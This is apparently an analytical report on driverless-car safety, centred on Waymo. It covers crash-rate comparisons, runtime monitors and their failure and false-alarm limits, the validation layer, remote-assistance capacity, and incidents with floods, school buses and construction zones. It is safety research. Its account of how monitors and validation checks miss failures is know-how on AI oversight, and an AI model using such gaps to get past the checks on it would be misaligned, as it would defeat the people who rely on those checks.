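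The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes and used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gave extra weight to the busy streets its cars use. The benchmarks also cover different periods. Waymo's cars had a lower rate than either benchmark, so the finding that they have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers is well supported, but the exact percentage difference depends heavily on the method.

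The IIHS study found no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and by chance they would have none about a third of the time. Rates for less common crash types are also uncertain. Waymo's rate for crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but it was based on three crashes, and the true rate could be well below the human rate or more than three times as high.

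Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. When Waymo was compared only with recent cars that had modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

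Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries between driverless and human crashes. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and nobody can be hurt inside an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes with human ones of similar severity and found that someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and its airbag figures show a reduction similar to the one in injuries.

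Jang also compared the kinds of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that reports crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front. If these systems often failed to react to strange obstacles, one would expect more crashes in which they drove into something.

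Understanding AI found much the same in 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When the Waymo made a mistake, it had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long.

Both reviews rely on the companies' own descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort the reports and tested it on 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle. From the companies' descriptions, the model identified this in only seven. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded points of contact. People who read only the descriptions may also judge the automated vehicles too favourably.

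### What other companies disclose

US companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to know how often vehicles from companies other than Waymo crash. A company with five crashes may be very safe or very dangerous, depending on how far its cars have driven.

Understanding AI reports that Tesla removes almost all the important information from the public versions of its crash reports, including the account of what happened. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. By July 2026 its cars had covered only about 380,000 driverless miles, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would be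 weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and May Mobility, which runs automated shuttles, reported two. Some of these vehicles had a safety driver. In one May Mobility crash, the driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which stopped the vehicle from turning. Baidu's robotaxi service had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Nearly all the statistical evidence about driverless safety therefore comes from one company.

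### From a good average to an unseen situation

Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many difficult situations, because they encounter them regularly over millions of miles a week and still have a much lower crash rate than human drivers. This is a fair argument about common dangers, such as Waymo's examples of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. But any developer would train on both, so success with them doesn't show what the cars would do in a situation absent from their training data.

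A low average crash rate can also hide complete failure in a rare situation. If a situation occurred once in 10 million miles and always led to an injury crash, it would account for only 0.1 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the overall rate would still be far below the human one.

The average also does not measure performance in conditions outside the data. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow. The comparison leaves out freeways as well. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California to intervene. The company's strong record on city streets was accurate but did not reveal this problem.

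Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these vehicles on data from millions of miles, not on a viral video or an isolated incident. This is good advice for estimating overall risk, but one car's mistake reveals more about its fleet than one person's mistake reveals about other drivers, because all the cars run much the same software. Most drivers will probably read a construction barrier correctly even if one person misreads it, but if one robotaxi misreads it, the others are likely to make the same mistake.

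Shared weaknesses are most serious when one event affects the whole fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. If they all have the same cause, nothing may happen for almost three years, and then all 1,000 cars stall at once. The average number of stalls is the same in both cases, but simultaneous stalls could block ambulances across a city.

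Mileage is the wrong measure of a fleet's experience with events like power cuts, because a fleet can drive 10 million miles in a city and go through only one. Koopman urges companies to plan for a surge in calls to remote staff during a power cut, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they haven't yet been through.

Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm a vehicle causes when it can't handle a situation. They don't count a robotaxi that blocks a road for 45 minutes, even if it delays a fire engine. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. In October 2025, for instance, one of its cars stopped on a freeway that had no shoulder, and two other vehicles collided as one of them tried to get round it. The exclusion makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out a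 kind of harm that seems especially likely when a car stops in response to an unfamiliar situation.

Even so, the cars must have met many surprises in 271 million miles that no engineer had listed, and the crash rate puts an upper bound on the harm they caused. Suppose a Waymo met one such surprise every 100,000 miles, or ten per million miles. Even if these surprises caused all of the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, at least 93% of the surprises would have passed without a reported injury in a crash involving the Waymo. This holds whatever the surprises were and whether or not anyone noticed them, which is a strong argument against the claim that these cars are helpless whenever something new happens.

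Waymo's expansion is also some evidence that its system can generalise. In the Atlanta area, where it had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026, its injury crash rate was 87% below the benchmark, about as good as in its older cities. The company maps each city in detail before carrying passengers there, so the streets are not entirely new to the cars. But it can't prepare the cars for every local driving habit, and a system that had only memorised Phoenix would probably have done much worse in Atlanta.

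The crash record can't show why a particular unexpected situation ended without harm. The software may have interpreted the situation correctly, the car may have just stopped, or other drivers or remote staff may have helped. An outsider would need the company's records of what the car detected, what it did and who helped it to tell which of these happened.

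## How a system notices the unfamiliar and gets human help

A car that can't work out how to cross a flooded junction may still be safe if it detects the problem early enough to stop or ask someone for help. Suppose a car would mishandle 50 of the next 1,000 unfamiliar situations it meets. If it recognises 45 of those 50 in time to stop safely, only five remain dangerous, even though it is no better at driving through floods.

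Hodge and colleagues describe three things a monitor can detect while a system runs: an input unlike the training data, uncertainty in the model, and an unsafe output, such as a path that leads into a wall. Developers also have to decide what a vehicle does after an alarm. Slowing down a little does almost no harm, but a needless stop on a highway can cause a crash.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

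*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presents SelfOracle, a monitor that scores how unusual camera images are, and tests it in a driving simulator. One version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The researchers trained it only on normal driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. The researchers then fitted a statistical curve to the scores from normal driving and used it to choose an alarm threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 10,000.

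In 72 simulated drives with added darkness, rain, fog or snow, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the cases in which the car crashed or left the road, up to six seconds in advance. But bad weather changes nearly the whole image, while a construction worker holding a stop sign changes only a small part of it and might barely affect SelfOracle's score. A dead transmission doesn't change the image at all, so the fault management system has to detect it.

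A more basic problem is that unusual inputs are not always the ones a model fails on. A driving model may handle a kangaroo correctly and miss a pedestrian on an ordinary street. Two studies measured how much this matters. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tried to predict when an object detector would miss a person in a photograph. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict large errors in a model that maps nearby lanes and in another that plans the car's path.

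Both studies report AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect monitor scores 100%.

| Failure to predict | Unusualness scores | Trained on failures, using the model's internal values | Trained on failures, using outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed people in familiar kinds of photograph | 52.5–54.3% | 92.9% | – |
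| Missed people in unfamiliar kinds of image | 52.4–68.9% | 80.3% | – |
| Badly drawn lanes | 63.6–72.9% | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| Planned path far from the human driver's | – | 86.8% | 92.4% |

On familiar photographs, the unusualness scores predicted failures barely better than guessing. They generally did better on cartoons, sketches, paintings and bad weather, where unfamiliarity makes failure more likely. The monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on past failures was better in both cases, but it also got worse on unfamiliar images, where a monitor is most needed. On familiar photographs, rejecting the images that the monitor rated as risky raised the share of people the detector found in the remaining images from 64% to 85%. On unfamiliar images, the share rose only from 29% to 34%.

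Advani and colleagues found that a monitor could predict the planning model's failures well from the car's motion, driving command and planned path. Adding the model's internal values brought no clear improvement. This is useful for regulators and other outsiders, who may be able to obtain a vehicle's outputs more easily than the model itself.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several models on the same data and have a monitor treat disagreement between their answers as a warning. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) explains that such models tend to agree where training examples are plentiful and disagree where they are sparse. D'Amour and colleagues observed the same behaviour when their 50 copies of an image classifier diverged on distorted photographs, but they saw it as a weakness.

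Disagreement between models is a poor guide when they all make the same mistake. For example, if every copy of a driving model has learned to follow a road printed on a wall, the copies will agree to steer into the wall. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* also points out that a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement if everything the models can observe looks simple.

Models built differently should be less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a group of models with slightly different designs estimated its own uncertainty better than a group of identical ones, and its average prediction error was 11% lower. But the models also differed in size, so the variety in design may not explain the whole gain.

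Running several large models in a car takes a lot of computing power. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that needs less, in which one model generates 128 possible paths at once and the spread of their speeds serves as a measure of uncertainty. Taking this uncertainty into account raised the model's driving score on one benchmark by only 1.7%.

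### Learning from past failures

The Technical University of Munich and BMW developed the best-known failure predictor for driving. NVIDIA's *German Researchers Develop Early Warning AI for Self-Driving Systems* reports that it learned from 2,500 real traffic situations and predicted failures up to seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy. According to Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, the researchers trained a model to distinguish recordings from before a human driver had to take over from recordings of successful driving. The model was right 78.8% of the time using only data on the car's motion, 79.6% using planned paths, 85.1% using camera images, and 89.1% using all three.

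Seven seconds is enough time for many responses. A truck at 100 km/h covers about 194 metres in that time, more than it normally needs to stop. But the predictor detects patterns that resemble earlier failures, so it may miss a new kind of failure.

Rare events also make false alarms a serious problem. If a share p of driving situations lead to a failure, and a monitor flags a share r of those and a share f of the harmless ones, then

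P(failure | alarm) = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Kuhn reports that the combined predictor caught over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Suppose a monitor with exactly those two rates checks every ten-second stretch of driving, and one stretch in 10,000 leads to a failure. A million stretches then contain 100 failures. The monitor catches 86 of them, but it also flags about 150,000 of the 999,900 harmless stretches. About one alarm in 1,750 is real, and the car gets a false alarm nearly once a minute.

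A far better monitor, which catches 99% of failures and flags only 0.1% of harmless stretches, would produce 99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms would still be false. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about as low as the failure rate, 1 in 10,000. The monitor could still be very useful, because a false alarm about every three hours is tolerable if the car only slows down or asks a person to check.

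### Language models as judges

A vision-language model may recognise that a stop sign on a billboard doesn't apply to traffic. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses one to judge whether a car's behaviour suits an odd scene. The model first processes part of a video and determines what a careful driver should do. It then receives a description of what the car did and checks whether the two match.

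On 235 computer-generated clips, this method was right 83% of the time. It caught 77% of the inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of the appropriate ones. A simpler version that judged the whole video in one step caught 54% of the inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 7% of the appropriate ones.

The method was much better at detecting unnecessary reactions than missed hazards, which are usually more dangerous. In a closely related version of the test, it caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions, such as braking for a pictured stop sign, but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose in use. The method also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a powerful data-centre processor, so for now it is better suited to reviewing recordings than to stopping a car.

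Smaller models can be fast enough. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second, mainly by storing the model's values less precisely and making its calculations more efficient. They propose running such a model beside the main driving system and switching to a fail-safe system when it detects a problem. But with one compression method, the model detected only 10.6% of the anomalies in video, a problem that testing only on still images would have missed because it did reasonably well on those.

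A language model's stated confidence also needs careful handling. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), four models judging the same driving case gave 5%, 6%, 10% and 90% as their confidence that something was wrong. These models are older, and current ones may agree more often. Outside driving, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that the confidence language models stated at the end of a long task predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 85%, but that uncertainty early in the task did not. A warning at the end is still useful for a written report that someone can check, but it may come too late for a vehicle.

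### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo describes a separate validation layer in its cars that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. This layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is useful in situations that no one foresaw because it can reject a path that runs into a strange object without recognising the object.

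The layer can be wrong if the car no longer responds as the layer assumes. Suppose a car at 50 km/h plans to stop within 20 metres. With normal braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14 metres, so the plan passes. If a fault has halved the braking force, the car needs about 28 metres, so it overruns the 20-metre limit and hits whatever is just beyond it. The check works only if the layer receives an up-to-date estimate of what the brakes can do.

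The layer may also miss errors in how the car perceives its surroundings. If the sensors and software identify a flooded street as an open road, a path through the water breaks no traffic law and hits no detected object. Waymo calls the layer independent but doesn't say how much of its information comes from the same perception models as the driving software. Waymo also says the layer is based on AI and draws on reinforcement learning, so it is partly learned, and how well it handles situations absent from its own training is an open question too.

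### What remote staff may do

When a car's software is unsure, it can ask a person. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this remote assistance works. Aurora (2026) replied that its staff give a truck information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure, and that the truck acts on it only if it can do so safely. The other companies described different powers for their remote staff.

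| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Tesla | Change the car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh |
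| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | Several centres in the United States |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | Ann Arbor, Michigan |

Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Waymo's remote staff do other jobs, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. They don't watch the cars continuously, and they take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer.

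Messages between a Waymo car and staff take about 150 milliseconds one way if the staff are in the United States, and 250 milliseconds if they are abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats the longer delay as an unnecessary risk. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a stationary car is waiting several seconds for advice, though it would be a serious risk if staff were steering.

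Bad advice from remote workers is a more serious concern. The companies say their vehicles will reject unsafe suggestions, but Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. An outside audit of Waymo's programme in 2025 confirmed that its policies and practices follow the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show that a car will recognise every wrong answer.

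### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff help their vehicles. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen substantially. It also wrote that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers, so it considers the raw number of requests uninformative. That is a fair objection to publishing only the raw number, but Waymo could also publish how many requests staff answered and how often the answer changed what the car did. Waymo says such figures would help its competitors.

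Waymo (2026) says it has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week. That staffing level limits how much help the cars can get. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of such agents.

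Seventy people working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, or 10.6 seconds for each mile the fleet drives. A car travelling at 20 mph takes 180 seconds to cover a mile, so even without pauses, the agents could attend to the cars for at most 6% of the driving time. They therefore can't be secretly driving the fleet. But if an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, the same staff could help each car about once every three miles. The actual rate could be far lower, and the staffing numbers don't show by how much.

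### When the whole fleet asks at once

A staff of 70 agents may be enough on an ordinary day but far too small in an emergency. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an answer once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. This adds up to 1,500 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 25 of the 70 agents busy, so a car rarely has to wait.

Now suppose all the traffic lights fail in a city with 1,000 of these cars. Each car drives for two minutes, reaches a junction where it wants confirmation, and needs one minute of an agent's time. Even if all 70 agents help only this city, they can answer just 70 cars a minute. With 1,000 cars taking turns, each gets an answer about every 14.3 minutes:

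1,000 cars / 70 answers per minute ≈ 14.3 minutes

For every two minutes of driving, each car spends one minute getting help and more than 11 waiting for it. At any moment, about 790 of the 1,000 cars are waiting. The agents could keep up with roughly 210 such cars. To avoid long waits for all 1,000, the city would need about 333 agents.

These numbers are invented, but Waymo similarly said that the jams during a San Francisco power cut happened because a surge of requests to confirm dark traffic lights created a backlog. Hiring enough people for the worst day would leave most of them idle on other days. It is probably more practical to make the cars ask less often when many face the same problem, or to apply one answer to several cars. Zoox says it also monitors how busy its staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, which helps most if it happens before the cars get stuck.

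Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests other ways remote help could fail. A power cut might also disable the mobile network, or the cars might reject everything the staff suggest. Managing the queue of requests badly can make delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear a street. If the car at the front of the line is tenth in the queue, the nine cars behind it still can't move after staff have helped them.

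### Whether a pause in a live lane is good enough

A car's behavior while it waits matters as much as the length of the wait. SAE International's standard accepts even a stop in the vehicle's current path as a minimal risk condition (MRC). Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as an MRC.

Smith places a system at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC) while it waits for help. If it "would simply pause in an active lane of traffic" where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the right classification. This seems sound, because a level 3 system relies on a person to take over when it can't continue, and a car stuck in a lane until someone answers also relies on a person. The comparison isn't exact, since the remote worker advises the car but doesn't drive it. The classification also depends on how long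 the pause lasts, since a careful human driver would stop briefly at a dark traffic light too.

The companies' letters to Markey contain a general reply to Smith, though they don't mention Smith by name. Waymo says its software stays in control while waiting for help and can find a place to pull over if the connection is lost. Aurora says that if nobody answers, its truck will perform a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Zoox says its robotaxis can pull over and reach a minimal risk condition without any remote connection.

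The vehicles would meet Smith's standard if they always did this, but the companies are describing how they designed them, and in the jams Waymo cars apparently stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. A car that still has a connection but is in a slow queue for human help may not treat the delay as a lost connection, so it may keep waiting where it is. Waymo built its 2 mph tool to move a stopped car from a lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder, so it evidently expects that a car could stop there and need help to leave.

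### How much of the competence belongs to the staff

Markey's office argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. This is partly right, but it depends on what the help is for. Waymo's staff can't brake for a child who runs into the road, because they take seconds to answer and a collision could happen within one second. Avoiding sudden collisions therefore depends mostly on the onboard software.

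If a car stops at a strange road closure and finishes its trip by following a path that a person suggested, the software has shown that it can detect a problem and drive a suggested path safely, but it relied on the person to understand the closure.

Companies could separate the cars' contribution from the staff's by replaying real requests for help in simulation without the staff's answers. If most of the cars found their own way through or pulled over safely, the staff would mainly be saving time. If many stayed in the road or chose a dangerous path, much of the fleet's apparent ability to handle new situations would come from the people answering the requests.

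## Incidents in which deployed vehicles met unusual situations

Unlike crash rates, a detailed account of one incident can show which step failed. Five questions apply to every case: in what sense the situation was absent from the training data, whether anyone had foreseen it, whether the system detected it, what the vehicle did, and whether the later fix covered similar cases. Most of the well-documented cases involve Waymo, partly because it drives far more than its US competitors and discloses more.

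### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation left nearly a third of San Francisco without power, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped abruptly at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of a junction, and drivers had to swerve round them.

These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software sometimes sent staff a request to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog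 formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Each car therefore faced a fairly familiar situation, but the number of cars facing it at once was new. More training on dark traffic lights would have helped only if it had led the cars to send fewer requests. The event was also foreseeable. Smith notes that in late 2024, a year before the power cut, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport.

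Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many of them staff had confirmed or how long the cars waited. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that nearly 1,600 Waymos froze for at least two minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts the company's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 cars, so the 1,600 may include some cars more than once. If it counts separate stalls, and all of them happened at dark traffic lights, there was one long stall for every four or five successful crossings.

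The backlog may not have been the only cause. Axios reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks, which could have disconnected some cars from the staff, but Waymo's account doesn't mention this.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency planning. The outage information should help in another power cut, but not when the traffic lights work and the streets are full of people.

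### Crowds and fireworks

On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show. According to The Star, Waymo had prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre, agreeing to limit where passengers could order cars, and having a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles.

Reports of stalled Waymos nevertheless reached the centre more than two hours before the show began. The traffic kept tow trucks from reaching the cars that ran out of charge, and some drivers sat behind Waymos for more than three hours. Waymo said that several factors had caused the jams and that its cars had contributed to congestion in one neighbourhood.

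Cars that couldn't continue needed tow trucks, but the tow trucks needed clear roads, and the streets were gridlocked. This problem can arise even when everything in the street resembles the driving model's training data. A test with one stranded car on an ordinary evening would not have exposed it.

The crowd was also foreseeable. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on automated-vehicle policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told the New York Times that some events are edge cases for automated vehicles but not for transport. Large crowds gather in big cities on many weekends. Four days after the fireworks, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote that automated vehicles had repeatedly interfered with police, firefighters and paramedics, and that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases.

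That night, a man ran into the road in front of a stopped Waymo, set down a firework and lit it. Rose Peterson, a passenger, said the car drove over the firework as it exploded and kept going, despite a smell of burning, until it stalled at another junction. Another Waymo drove over a firework and caught fire.

Peterson's account doesn't show whether the software detected the firework. The software may have missed it, or detected a small object and treated it as safe to drive over, like a paper bag. Better detection would address the first error, but avoiding the second would require some understanding of why a person would put something down in the road and run away.

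### Floods, and a recall that came before its remedy

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* adds that the water swept the car into a creek.

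Deep water can differ from a car's training data in two ways. It changes how the road looks, and once the car is in it, steering and braking may no longer work normally. The software had detected the water, so the failure was in choosing how to respond. The car may have treated the water like a large puddle, for which slowing down is the right response, when it should have stopped, though Waymo's account doesn't explain the decision. The company had already considered floods, since its simulator had produced one for a public demonstration two months earlier.

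Waymo recalled the software on all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation. As an immediate remedy, applied on the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), which defines where and when the cars could drive, but did not change how they responded to water. NHTSA noted in its May 11 letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and required an amended report describing it.

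Nine days later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta. One empty Waymo got stuck and needed recovery, and the company said the storm had temporarily held up "a handful" of others. Waymo told AJC (2026), the city's main newspaper, that the water had risen before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo also uses other sources of weather information, but the restrictions evidently didn't take effect in time.

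Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in one of the other cars, and her 20-minute journey took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. It then drove onto a flooded road at normal speed and sat there for five to ten minutes before getting out. Finally, it took the right-hand lane under a bridge and got stuck again, while other cars passed easily through shallower water on the left.

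Her account suggests a different failure from the one in San Antonio. The San Antonio car slowed down, but a car that enters water at normal speed has probably not recognised how deep it is. Of the three, the stop in the car park counts most against the idea of a general-purpose fallback, because the car drove into the water while trying to reach safety. Knudsen also said that staff twice had to reverse the car out. Waymo has said that its remote staff suggest paths, so they may have suggested reversing and let the software drive.

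AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, and Waymo did not answer. A restriction triggered by rain would not keep a car out of such a flood on a dry day, so the car itself would have to assess the water.

Waymo halted service in five cities because of the risk of floods. By September it was carrying passengers in San Antonio again. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that the company had made its alerts respond faster to changing weather and its software better at detecting floodwater and changing course.

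A storm in San Francisco on November 18 gave some indication of how the updated cars behaved. Barmann's (2026) *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes. It stayed out of the water but blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger reported that his Waymo had pulled over at least ten times in an hour and a half. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* lists another car that the storm disabled, and reports that Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m.

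The car on Oak Street did better than the one in San Antonio at reaching a safe stop, but it did badly compared with a good driver, because other vehicles were getting through the shallow lane. The update may not explain the improvement, since the two streets differed in speed and probably in water depth. Still, a driver who refuses to enter water of unknown depth is often right, and people misjudge floods too. Firefighters rescued two people from their cars in floodwater elsewhere in San Francisco that morning.

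The passenger whose car pulled over ten times also lost contact with customer support and guessed that too many people were calling. If so, a queue had formed in this emergency as it had in the power cut, although Waymo may handle calls from passengers separately from requests sent by cars.

### School buses

US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in Austin, Texas. Developers know the rule and school buses are common, so there is no obvious reason to think the situation was absent from the training data.

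NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too soon. The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

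The feature had been in earlier software without causing this behaviour. The problem came from combining it with a change meant to improve prediction. A car that had handled school buses properly in July could therefore fail on the same street in September.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and in December decided to issue a recall. It linked 12 police citations to the fault. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* quotes an Austin school official who counted 20 citations between the start of the school year and December 1. Some of the other eight probably had a different cause that correcting one faulty inference would not fix. The school district had documented 23 violations by late January, and Education Week (2026) reports that violations continued after the recall.

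One of these later cases had little in common with the original fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

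In this case, the software detected a possible loading school bus, responded safely and requested help. The person who replied gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. Better detection would have prevented the violation only if it had made the software confident enough not to ask, or to reject the answer. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, so human drivers did not set a high standard for comparison.

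Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case on March 25, also while children were boarding. Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. The sequence of violations supports that conclusion, though several faults may have produced the same illegal manoeuvre.

### Closed freeway lanes

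Road works are also familiar to any developer, but each site has its own arrangement of signs, cones and vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars get information about closures and respond to them.

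On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A driver needs to recognise that a row of cones is a boundary as well as a set of objects to avoid. Software that gives priority to avoiding collisions may treat a gap between two cones as an escape route.

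A passenger's account of one such incident in May fits this explanation. Elliot Slade told the New York Times that his Waymo swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers while police shouted at it to stop. He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway.

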